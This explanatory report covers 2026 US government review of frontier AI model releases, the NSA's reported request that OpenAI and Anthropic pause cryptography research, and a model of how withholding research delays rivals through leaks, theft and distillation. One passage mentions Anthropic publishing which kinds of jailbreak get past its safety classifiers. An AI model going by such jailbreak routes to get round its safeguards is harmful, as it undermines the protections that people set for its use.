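OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked it to begin with a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. An unnamed source said the reason was GPT-5.6's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick spoke to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, two days before the launch to make sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved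 the model.

Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a memo seen by The Information. In public he called the limited launch "bad news". On 8 July, twelve days after the planned opening, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

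On 17 July CNBC contradicted the official's account, reporting from anonymous sources that a new programme called Gold Eagle would give a central government body authority over which partners receive new models early. Quartz (2026), which relays CNBC's account, says that companies would need Washington's approval before bringing partners into a launch. This would affect Project Glasswing and Daybreak, a similar OpenAI programme. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House again called participation voluntary. The executive order provides for officials and developers to choose trusted partners together, so the main disagreement is over whether a developer can overrule the officials.

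### The unpublished framework and later releases

The administration finished its review framework by the order's deadline of 1 August. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework. On 4 August, it met with several large companies in Washington to go through the draft. Forlini (2026) reported that only a select group would ever know the details.

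Journalists have reported part of the framework's contents. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the government would keep models in high-security environments and log everyone who used them, and officials from several agencies would share the review. The framework reportedly doesn't specify who counts as a trusted partner, or whether a foreign government could be one. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), it also states that it doesn't restrict open models once their developers have released them. Politico's sources, cited by Semafor, expected the reviews to cover only the top models from US developers and to exempt cheaper ones. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner listed which models it covers among the questions no outsider could answer.

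This secrecy makes it impossible to compile a full list of the models officials have reviewed. The table lists the cases with some public record.

| Model | What officials did | What happened to the release |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Opposed access for about 70 more organisations on 30 April | Anthropic announced a larger expansion on 2 June |
| Fable 5 | Helped test its safeguards before launch, then required an export licence | Closed to everyone from 12 June, open again on 1 July |
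| Mythos 5 | Required an export licence, then exempted chosen partners | Closed from 12 June, open to some US organisations after 26 June |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked for a limited preview and approved the customers | Wider launch delayed by at least twelve days |
| Mythos 5.2 | Nothing that Anthropic or the government has announced | Available to organisations that Anthropic has vetted |

Officials delayed or narrowed several of these releases but didn't permanently block any of them. The last row is the hardest to interpret. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the vetting as the company's own, but officials may also see the list. If Gold Eagle works as CNBC described, officials would have to approve the list.

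### Whether the review is voluntary

Critics say this arrangement is effectively a licensing system. Conner makes the argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. He concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that officials now set the standard a model must meet, choose its early users and influence its release date, all without a statute from Congress. He also thinks the order against Anthropic works as a threat to every other lab. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after Anthropic, its main rival, lost its best products overnight.

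The administration can point to the text of the executive order. No published rule requires a developer to submit a model, and no known penalty applies to one that declines. Some evidence also suggests that fear was not OpenAI's only reason for cooperating. Axios's source said the company had been working with the administration on the release since before the order against Anthropic. Labs also had agreements with CAISI for pre-release testing well before these events. Hoefer, who works in government relations, told Axios that the framework is "a pre-release cooperation mechanism".

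Government review would be voluntary if a lab could release a highly capable model without it and face nothing worse than official disapproval. No lab is publicly known to have tried this since June, and the order against Anthropic gives other labs a good reason not to. Anthropic had cooperated before releasing Fable 5, and US officials were among those who tested the model's safeguards, but the company still received an export order three days after launch.

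The critics are therefore closer to the truth about an American lab with a model as capable as Mythos. Review is legally voluntary for such a lab, but "voluntary" doesn't adequately describe the choice it faces. "Licensing for frontier AI" is still too broad, because the reported framework doesn't restrict open models after release and nobody needs permission to train a model or use it internally. In one respect the labs are worse off than under a real licensing law, because they lack the safeguards courts expect in such a law. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the current arrangement "opaque, almost vibes-based".

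### The case for review and the objections to it

A model that finds software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, so it matters who gets it first. If the NSA can study a model for a month, it can learn which kinds of system are newly at risk. Trusted partners can then find and fix flaws in their own software before the public, including criminals and foreign spies, gets the model. The executive order also created a clearinghouse to check reported flaws and coordinate repairs. Semafor adds that early access would help the government's hacking operations as well as its defences, which partly explains why officials want to keep the process private.

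How much review this justifies depends on whether officials consider what other models can do. Hoefer distinguishes two approaches. Under an incremental-risk approach, the government restricts a model only if it gives adversaries something they can't get elsewhere. Anthropic's tests on eight other models would then count heavily against the June order. Under a capability-based approach, the government can restrict a model for having a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. This could cover almost every frontier model, but Hoefer thinks critics dismiss it too easily, because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. It is also easier to apply, since officials don't need to know what every other model can do. The government has never said which approach it uses.

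Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Amodei called for this power in an essay published days before the letter arrived, provided that outside experts assess the model and that there are protections against favouritism. So the two sides disagree mainly about how the state should use the power.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer that knew the exact tests could train its model to pass them, and the tests might reveal what the NSA is most worried about. But those reasons don't explain why officials also withhold the procedure, including who makes the decision and how a company can contest it. Semafor compares the framework unfavourably with drug approval and car safety tests, which would inspire little confidence if nobody knew how they worked. It also suggests a less sinister explanation for the secrecy, that the science of testing these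 models is so immature that there is not yet much to hide.

Keeping the review framework secret also favours the companies that have read it, because a small developer that doesn't know the threshold can't tell whether its next model will cross it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that groups on both the left and the right want the framework published.

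Conner worries that officials could show political favouritism by giving one party's national committee early access before an election and denying it to the other, or by holding up one company's model while a competitor linked to the president's family goes ahead. These cases are hypothetical, and he offers no evidence that anything similar has happened. However, outsiders would struggle to detect such favouritism under the present system because they can't see who asked for access or why officials refused.

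Restricting access can also harm the defenders whom the government wants to help. Glasswing partners had Mythos 5 for three days before they lost it, and the first organisations to get it back, two weeks later, were all American. Chatham House notes that the ban shut out cyber defenders in allied countries, and it argues that excluding foreign AI safety institutes weakens the evidence everyone relies on. Attackers kept their other tools, including the models that could reproduce Amazon's demonstration. The interruption was short, but defenders who expect to lose access without notice may be reluctant to depend on the model at all.

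Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) raises the objection that limits on American releases could slow US companies and help Chinese rivals sell competing models. The twelve-day delay of GPT-5.6 probably had little such effect. A longer or less predictable delay could matter more, since labs often release new models only months apart.

Congress could replace the present arrangement with a statute but had not done so by the start of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting her FRONTIER Act bill to expand incident reporting and add audit requirements. Separately, a business leaders' group wanted the government to have explicit authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

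### Why Commerce could close a model but not withdraw a paper

The June order worked quickly because customers had access to the models but not the weights, and Anthropic could withdraw that access. Commerce needed only one letter to the company to shut down a service that, by Anthropic's count, had reached hundreds of millions of people, and another to bring it back. Commerce could not have recalled an open-weight model this way, and the reported exemption for released open models may simply reflect that limit.

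The order also depended on Anthropic's decision to obey. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The controls ended before any court ruled on whether it could, so that question is still open. Other labs now know that the government is willing to send such a letter and that a leading lab complied within hours.

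Nothing in the episode stopped Anthropic from publishing research. The company publicly criticised the government on the night it received the letter. On 30 June it described how its classifiers work, which kinds of jailbreak can get past them and how it proposed to grade their severity. A government trying to suppress research on AI security would have taken an interest in that information. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6, but they are not known to have asked it to withhold any paper about the model.

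Banning a paper would have been much harder, because published information falls outside the export rules and courts are very suspicious of prior restraints. The word "publication" in the executive order's disclaimer refers to publishing models, so it doesn't settle whether the government can ban a paper.

One of Anthropic's promises did concern publication. It agreed to give officials its reports on how people misuse its models before publishing them. This gives the government advance notice but no veto, roughly what the NSA had under the voluntary review of cryptography papers in the 1980s.

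## The NSA's request to limit AI research on cryptography

In late 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Such a request goes further than the release reviews that began in June, because it limits what labs investigate as well as what they offer customers.

### Why nobody can patch a mathematical weakness

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Browsers and messaging apps set up private connections between strangers using public-key encryption, which relies on calculations that are much easier to do than to undo. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but recovering them from their product could take it many trillions of years for the common 2048-bit version of the RSA system, according to Metz's *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting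 closer*. Nobody has proved that these calculations can't be undone quickly, as AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* points out. Cryptographers trust a problem because many capable people have tried to solve it and failed.

A programmer can fix a software bug and send users an update, but if the weakness is in an algorithm's mathematics, even a program that follows its specification perfectly is insecure. Longer keys sometimes delay the problem, but the lasting remedy is to replace the algorithm everywhere people use it. NIST, the US standards agency, calls the ability to do this crypto agility and lists places where an algorithm may need replacing, from applications to hardware. Some devices check their own software with an algorithm built into a chip, so the owner may have to buy a new device to replace the algorithm.

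Replacement also protects only future messages. According to the NSA, adversaries are already storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later.

Governments and companies had started replacing public-key encryption before AI models found anything, because a large enough quantum computer could break most of the encryption now in use. NIST has standardised several "post-quantum" algorithms that should resist such a computer. Two of the main ones, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on problems about lattices, which are repeating grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

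### From the lattice papers to the joint statement

Anthropic had published AI-made cryptanalysis (the study of how to break ciphers) months before the NSA's warning. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), by the cryptographer Matthew Green, describes two results from July. The first was an improved attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a very common cipher. The second was a weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST was considering as a post-quantum standard. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found the HAWK weakness in about 60 hours, after experts had reviewed the scheme for two years. HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme. Publication put few people at risk because HAWK was still only a candidate.

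In November Anthropic had new results on lattices, and this time it showed drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing. Rumours spread in the meantime. According to thezvi's timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on 25 November that he was virtually certain the labs were withholding cryptographic "bombshells". Elon Musk then wrote that he had heard a lab had cracked 2048-bit RSA, which secures online banking.

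Anthropic published its results on the evening of 30 November, and they were much milder than the rumours. The main paper gives an algorithm for quantum computers that would speed up attacks on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but only for keys far longer than anyone uses. At real key sizes, older attacks are faster. Hindustan Times' *Are AI models putting cryptography at risk?* adds that the attack would take more operations than there are atoms in the observable universe. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of 21 cryptographers, worked with Anthropic on the results and recommended continuing the move to post-quantum systems. Three other papers in the set raised Anthropic's confidence in a related family of lattice systems.

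On 2 December the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their own move. It also disclosed that several AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. In a joint statement with the White House cyber office and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA judged that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". This wording does not rule out a threat that is immediate but narrow, or one that is widespread but not immediate.

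Eight technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed the US call to upgrade encryption systems. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it’s a big deal" (quoted in Associated Press, *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026).

The *New York Times* and the *Financial Times* reported the NSA's request the next day. On Saturday 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic published a joint statement explaining that the government's announcement had referred to weaknesses their researchers had found separately. These weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the companies and the administration as issuing coordinated statements to calm people after a week of mixed messages. Bitcoin had fallen sharply during that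 week, and an unnamed US official had said that people didn't need to hoard food.

### What the labs confirm and what newspapers report

In the joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic confirm that they promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards so that their models don't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

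The request for a pause is less certain. *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises the *New York Times* account, which relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. In that account, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small, separate team coordinating closely with the agency. The NSA had also reportedly been using AI to check cryptographic standards for months without sharing the results, and OpenAI had reportedly sealed off its own cryptography research earlier. The *Financial Times* reported the same request. As of 4 December, neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied it, and the joint statement the next day didn't mention it.

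The request is fairly credible because two newspapers reported it from their own sources. The many websites that repeat their stories add no evidence. The evidence for the discovery itself is stronger. Ollie Whitehouse, the technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called it new and valid, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. He spoke on the record and works for neither a lab nor the US government, though nobody has explained how he learned of the discovery.

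HeadTopics places the request before the rumours began. If that is right, Anthropic published its four lattice papers after the NSA had asked it to pause. The agency may have accepted this, since Anthropic had shown the government drafts and the results endangered nobody. Either way, the request evidently didn't stop Anthropic from publishing some of its cryptographic work.

Nobody has officially identified the affected systems, though two of the *Financial Times*'s sources said that 2048-bit RSA was not among them. People have been looking for clues elsewhere, much as Flyorov did in the physics journals of 1942. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA told its operators to find and remove several methods, including some that secure websites, sign software and protect cryptocurrencies. The NSA doesn't claim in the guidance that anyone has broken these methods, and it doesn't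 currently approve any of them for the operators' networks anyway. On 3 December Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a common public-key standard. Outsiders may have correctly guessed the affected systems from such signs, or the companies may just have been bringing forward changes they had already planned.

It is also unknown whether the request has legal force. No public account mentions an order, a statute or a penalty, and nobody has published the request's wording.

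### How this differs from coordinated disclosure

Security researchers customarily handle dangerous findings through coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the product's maker privately and sets a deadline for publication. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for software flaws, gives makers 90 days. The CERT Coordination Center, an American clearinghouse for such reports, normally allows 45. Researchers set deadlines because companies used to ignore reports they could keep quiet about.

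| | Usual coordinated disclosure | The withheld cryptography findings |
|---|---|---|
| Who learns first | The maker of the flawed product | The US government; the labs also briefed, or let officials brief, at least one infrastructure company |
| Who sets the date | The finder, usually by a deadline published in advance | The labs in consultation with the government; neither has announced a date |
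| What ends the silence | A patch, the deadline, or signs that attackers already know | Nobody has said |
| What outsiders can check | The full technical details, often after users have had time to update | That officials and the labs agree a weakness exists |

Part of the difference is that no single maker can repair a mathematical weakness. Thousands of organisations may use the same algorithm, and telling all of them about the weakness would be close to publishing it. A 90-day deadline would also be reckless if most users needed years to change systems.

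The lattice papers followed the custom more closely. Anthropic shared drafts with cryptographers in November, independent experts assessed them, and the full proofs came out the same month. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to*, treats the episode as a useful case study and wishes everyone had waited for the papers instead of speculating. Elliot Glazer, whom thezvi quotes, thought the weeks of secrecy over a harmless result had caused the panic. He had a point about the panic, but Anthropic could only be confident the result was harmless once others had examined it.

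Researchers often involve public agencies when a flaw affects power grids or hospitals, so a government role isn't necessarily a departure from the custom. The lack of an end date is more unusual. In 1981 the NSA agreed to return academics' papers promptly and to let them appeal its advice to a committee. No comparable terms are public for the two labs.

### Time to migrate, and its costs

The main argument for withholding is that organisations change their cryptography slowly, and if the labs published a working method now, attackers could use it against everyone who hadn't finished. An executive order of June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum systems, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important ones. Britain also aims for 2035, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.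 OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended, and Cloudflare has moved its target from 2029 to the end of 2027. A bank with old hardware and hundreds of suppliers will probably take much longer than these companies.

Messages that an adversary has already copied strengthen this argument, because migration can't protect them and keeping the method quiet is the only protection they have left. Many of those messages lose value with age. A military plan may be worthless to a spy in five years, although a medical record or an informant's name could still do harm.

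However, the weaknesses may not stay secret for long enough, because a third lab may soon find them too. Withholding them until most of the world has migrated would work only if no capable rival found them for the better part of a decade. A delay of a year or two could still help, because the organisations that carry the most traffic are also among the quickest to migrate. Withholding therefore makes more sense as a way to protect these early movers than as a way to protect everybody.

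Secrecy also makes it harder for those organisations to decide what to move first. A hospital that reads the NSA's advisory learns that it should hurry, but not which of its systems are exposed. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the agency wants operators to list every algorithm they depend on, which would be sensible advice even without a new discovery. Officials can brief the largest companies privately, as someone briefed Cloudflare, but this favours firms the officials already know.

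Withholding findings also makes independent checking harder. Because CIRG had the papers, it could confirm that the lattice attack was impractical. For the withheld findings, the public has to rely on assurances from the government and the companies. CIRG had asked the labs to share their findings and to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they put into each. Failed attacks are useful information because engineers choosing between post-quantum schemes would want to know if a very capable model had spent a month attacking one without success. A lab could probably publish much of this without showing attackers how to break a system, but a general pause would stop it from collecting the evidence.

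The NSA also has its own interest in secrecy. It intercepts foreign communications, so a weakness in common encryption is useful to it as long as foreigners don't hear of it. IBM's experience in the 1970s is a close precedent. While designing the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard, IBM researchers discovered a powerful general technique for attacking ciphers. IBM strengthened its own design against the technique but, after talks with the NSA, kept it secret. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained in 1994 that disclosure would have reduced the American advantage over other countries. Two Israeli academics found the technique independently around 1990. Before that, other people had designed ciphers without knowing that they needed to resist it.

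The precedent doesn't show that the NSA intends to exploit the new findings, and the agency's public behaviour suggests that defence matters to it at the moment. An agency that mainly wanted to keep reading foreign traffic would have had reason to stay silent on 2 December, since foreign governments also read its press releases. But the NSA could urge Americans to migrate while using the weakness against anyone who migrates more slowly. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. Neither the agencies nor the labs have said whether the findings went through that process.

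### Goldwasser's distinction between disclosure and discovery

The labs' joint statement cites Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest award, for laying much of cryptography's theoretical foundation. Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) accepts much of what the government wants. She welcomes closer coordination between the labs, security agencies and cryptographers, and considers responsible disclosure essential when a discovery threatens systems in use.

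She objects to "slowing down scientific discovery itself", which she distinguishes from caution about releasing a result. She argues that cryptography owes much of its strength to decades of open inquiry, peer review and attempted attacks. A system that nobody is allowed to attack may look secure only because nobody has tested it. She also argues that nobody can count on mathematical discoveries staying inside one country or a few labs, so slowing legitimate research doesn't keep adversaries from making similar ones. She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells products that compute on encrypted data. The company benefits if customers keep trusting cryptography, though her argument doesn't depend on her authority.

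A good reply to her second reason is that a pause can be useful even if it only delays adversaries, and that OpenAI and Anthropic aren't typical researchers. If their unreleased models are better at mathematics than anything else in the world, they might find an attack this year that nobody else would find until next year. Once they find it, a spy can steal it. CBS News notes that the labs have recently proved hackable. Each additional researcher who knows a method also makes a leak more likely. On this view, a small team is a reasonable compromise, because some research continues while fewer people have the results.

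The reply works best for the older algorithms. Once the labs know that a system is weak and the government has told people to stop using it, a second attack adds little reason to leave. The reply works much less well for the post-quantum standards, which the world is moving towards. If those have a flaw, the best time to find it is before billions of devices depend on them. Green made this point in July, writing that there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis" (reproduced in Willison, 2026). HAWK is an example of a flaw being found early.

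A pause on all cryptography research would therefore stop the most valuable work along with the most dangerous. It isn't clear from the newspaper accounts whether the NSA wanted a pause that broad. The reported exception for a small team may cover the new standards, but a small team working closely with an intelligence agency would struggle to provide the open scrutiny that Goldwasser has in mind.

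### Whether the labs could have refused

Formally, OpenAI and Anthropic could have refused the NSA's request, since no statute plainly allows the agency to order a private company to stop studying mathematics. Export rules might have applied to the labs' foreign researchers, and a patent application could have led to a secrecy order on a finding, but neither gives the NSA general control over research.

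Both labs also had their own reasons to keep the methods secret. They rely on the encryption in which they found weaknesses, and either would face lasting blame if thieves used a method it had published. Anthropic had held back Mythos Preview in April before any official asked. Both labs would probably have withheld these methods without being told to, so their silence is weak evidence of government pressure.

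The pause is a better test of the labs' independence because their interests differ from the agency's here. Each company wants to know what its models can do before release, and each would worry about falling behind the other. In their joint statement, the companies defend testing models on cryptography as best practice and repeat Goldwasser's warning about slowing research. They would have had little reason to include these points if they had happily agreed to a broad pause. They may have been disagreeing politely with the request, or telling the public that they had agreed to something narrower.

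The NSA has no power to fine a lab, but its director decides which models count as covered frontier models, and it belongs to a government that forced Anthropic to close two products in June. In speech cases, American courts consider whether a government request is coercive in practice. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had written to book distributors about titles it found objectionable and thanked them in advance for their cooperation. The commission could only recommend prosecution and had no power to ban a book, but the Supreme Court still treated the letters as censorship because distributors reasonably didn't feel free to ignore them. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court unanimously confirmed that officials may persuade private companies but may not coerce them to suppress speech, and that judges should consider the official's authority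 and any threat of punishment.

A lab could use these cases against a demand that it withhold a paper. They would help less against a pause, since running a model on a mathematical problem is harder to describe as speech than publishing the answer. No public evidence shows that anyone at the NSA threatened either company. The closest thing to pressure on the record is a mild statement by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. On 5 December he said it was critical that the companies act responsibly "as they committed in the historic White House Accord", a voluntary agreement they had signed in September. Caputo and colleagues report that the White House circulated his remarks alongside the labs' own statement. Such a reminder from him isn't a threat, but it does make a voluntary promise something officials can hold a company to.

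On the available evidence, the labs' secrecy about their methods looks mostly voluntary. If they agreed to a pause, that decision looks less voluntary, because after June either company would have had to consider how refusing might hurt it elsewhere, even if nobody at the NSA raised the subject.

If members of the small team need security clearances to work with the NSA, they will have to sign secrecy agreements like the one the Supreme Court enforced in *Snepp*. The government can also more easily classify research it helps to direct than research a company does alone. A lab might therefore agree to the arrangement freely and find a year later that it no longer had the right to publish what its team had discovered.

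## Whether restricting research results delays rivals, and at what cost

Restricting research results delays rivals only until someone else discovers or obtains the results. Nobody can measure that delay in advance, because it depends on work that rivals haven't finished. A simple model helps show what affects it.

### A model of rediscovery

Suppose N groups are independently looking for the same result, and each finds it at an average rate of r times a year. The expected wait for the first discovery is 1/(N × r) years. With r = 0.5, one group alone needs two years on average, and six groups need 1/(6 × 0.5) years, or four months. If a restriction stops four of the six, the other two need 1/(2 × 0.5) years, or one year, so the restriction delays the expected discovery by eight months. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows r for a real discovery.

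The wait averages a year, but it could be much shorter. The chance that neither remaining group has succeeded after t years is e^(−t), which is 61% after six months and 14% after two years, so a government that needed two years would probably not get them.

The table shows what happens when the assumptions change.

| Assumption | Wait with six groups | Wait with two groups left |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, independent groups with r = 0.5 | 4 months | 12 months |
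| One strong group (rate 2) and five weak ones (rate 0.2 each); the strong one stays free | 4 months | 5.5 months |
| The same groups, but the restriction stops the strong one | 4 months | 30 months |
| Equal groups, but a restricted group already has the result and leaks it about once a year | 4 months | 6 months |
| Equal groups, but the free ones relied on the others' papers, so their rate falls to 0.25 | 4 months | 24 months |
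| All groups must wait a year for a missing ingredient, then each succeeds at a rate of 6 | 12.3 months | 13 months |

The rates at which separate groups would find a withheld result add up, so which groups a restriction covers matters more than how many. The delay an American order causes therefore depends mostly on how good the foreign labs outside its reach are. A leak shortens the delay in the same way as an extra group working on the problem.

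Shared ideas can lengthen or shorten the delay. If unrestricted groups depend on the restricted groups' papers, a ban slows them too. But AI researchers everywhere read the same literature and wait for the same faster chips, so several groups may become ready to make a discovery at about the same time. In that case, stopping most of them delays the discovery by about three weeks.

In the model, a group that has searched for three years is also no closer to the result than one that started today. Progress in real research accumulates, so a restriction imposed when rivals are close to the result will delay them less than the formula predicts.

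### How far behind the followers are

The best evidence on catching up concerns whole models. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 with earlier frontier models, using an index that combines many benchmarks. On average, the open models trailed the closed frontier by four months. The test was generous, because it counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in just 5% of repeated recalculations. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag was six months. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

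The true gap may be larger. Closed labs don't always release their best models, and open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models* compares the two kinds of benchmark and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it says the data are imperfect.

Governments may care more about hacking ability than about average scores. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, put the previous version, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind, and had earlier measured gaps of six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American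 models, which is consistent with a lag of several months.

All these figures are backward-looking. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01, distinguishes how long ago the frontier was at a follower's current level from how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. A government deciding whether to withhold research results needs to know the second, which it has to forecast.

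Lag data also can't isolate the effect of secrecy. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) treats computing power as the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier, and reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Followers would therefore probably trail even if every lab published everything. A rival that understood a new method on the day of its release might still need three months for a training run, which alone could account for most of a four-month lag.

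American labs withheld more of their methods after 2023, but Epoch's estimate of the lag rose only from three months to four. Secrecy may have had little effect, or it may have kept rivals from catching up.

Experts disagree about how much AI labs know that is worth protecting. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay urging much tighter security, predicted that within a few years algorithmic breakthroughs would matter more than a computing cluster ten or a hundred times larger. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI* doubts that AI companies have much "secret sauce", because open-weight models aren't far behind despite less computing power and worse data. That inference is reasonable for the methods behind released models, but it can't rule out a recent breakthrough that a lab hasn't used in a product yet.

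### What a secret method is worth

Estimates of algorithmic progress give a rough measure of how much a secret training method is worth. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), says that the computing needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a method that halves the computing needed for training is worth about eight months of ordinary progress. A rival could catch up to that level without learning the method, by waiting eight months or buying twice as many chips, although the leader would have moved on in the meantime. The estimate comes from years when labs still published many of their methods, and progress would probably slow if they all stopped.

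The time taken to rediscover secret results has varied widely. Academics found GCHQ's secret public-key cryptography after a few years, and IBM's secret attack after about fifteen. OpenAI and Anthropic made their separate cryptography findings within months of each other. These cases probably overrepresent failures of secrecy, because historians haven't heard of the secrets that nobody has rediscovered.

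Some well-known examples from AI are cases of copying. Epoch AI reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and that several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1. These teams knew that such systems could be built, and they had some public information to start from. Epoch compares this to the four-minute mile, which others tried much harder to break once one runner had done it. In the model's terms, even an announcement with no information about the method raises r for everyone.

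### How results escape

A publication ban stops authors from telling the whole world at once, but a rival has other ways to learn.

| Route | What a rival gets | Effect of a publication ban |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, talk or posted code | The method | Closes the route if the authors obey |
| Staff changing employers | The method and practical know-how | None, though contracts or export rules may apply |
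| Theft | The method, code or weights | None |
| Inference from a product | Proof that something works, and clues about how | None, though a release review can delay it |
| Distillation | Some of the model's abilities | None, though limits on access can reduce it |

Leaks through staff are the hardest to prevent. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now leads a security research centre at Georgetown University, notes in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that a training secret may fit in a single sentence, and that researchers often carry such secrets between companies and countries. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways such knowledge can get out. The experts they consulted thought that even weak adversaries could exploit human failings, such as an employee talking too freely at a conference. A publication ban may make this worse, because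 a rival that can't read about a method has more reason to hire someone who knows it.

Thieves have already taken several kinds of secrets from AI companies. Toner notes that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, and that a court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, in January 2026 of stealing confidential material, much of it about Google's AI chips. In April 2026, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading labs. A frontier model's weights probably also take up several terabytes, so stealing them is difficult but possible.

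A published security fix can reveal a flaw to attackers even if no one publishes a paper about it. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could study fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and turn them into working attacks on six releases of the browser. Each attack cost about $1,000.

Distillation copies a model's abilities without revealing how they were developed. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges to distill its models. Toner stresses that developers can't steal a model outright through distillation. It mainly gives them training data, so they can shorten or skip some stages of training but must still do the rest.

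Distillation also transfers less ability to smaller models. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model, a version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can cut the computing a follower needs by a factor of several, though probably less than ten. A lab can limit distillation by offering its best model only to chosen customers or by monitoring use more closely, but closer monitoring would also block some legitimate customers.

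A publication ban works best for a finding that only a few people know and no product uses, such as a mathematical attack on a cipher. It is much less effective for a training method once a product built with that method is on sale.

### Checking that restricted research has stopped

Governments could go further and forbid the research itself, which would leave less to leak. They would then have to detect anyone who continued it. Scher's June 2026 paper lists 28 mechanisms that countries might use to do this under an international agreement. It deliberately leaves open which research to ban. The ban would cover work that makes frontier models more capable, and might cover work that defeats the monitoring, such as ways to train a model across many scattered sites. Under such a ban, OpenAI or Anthropic could still sell their existing models.

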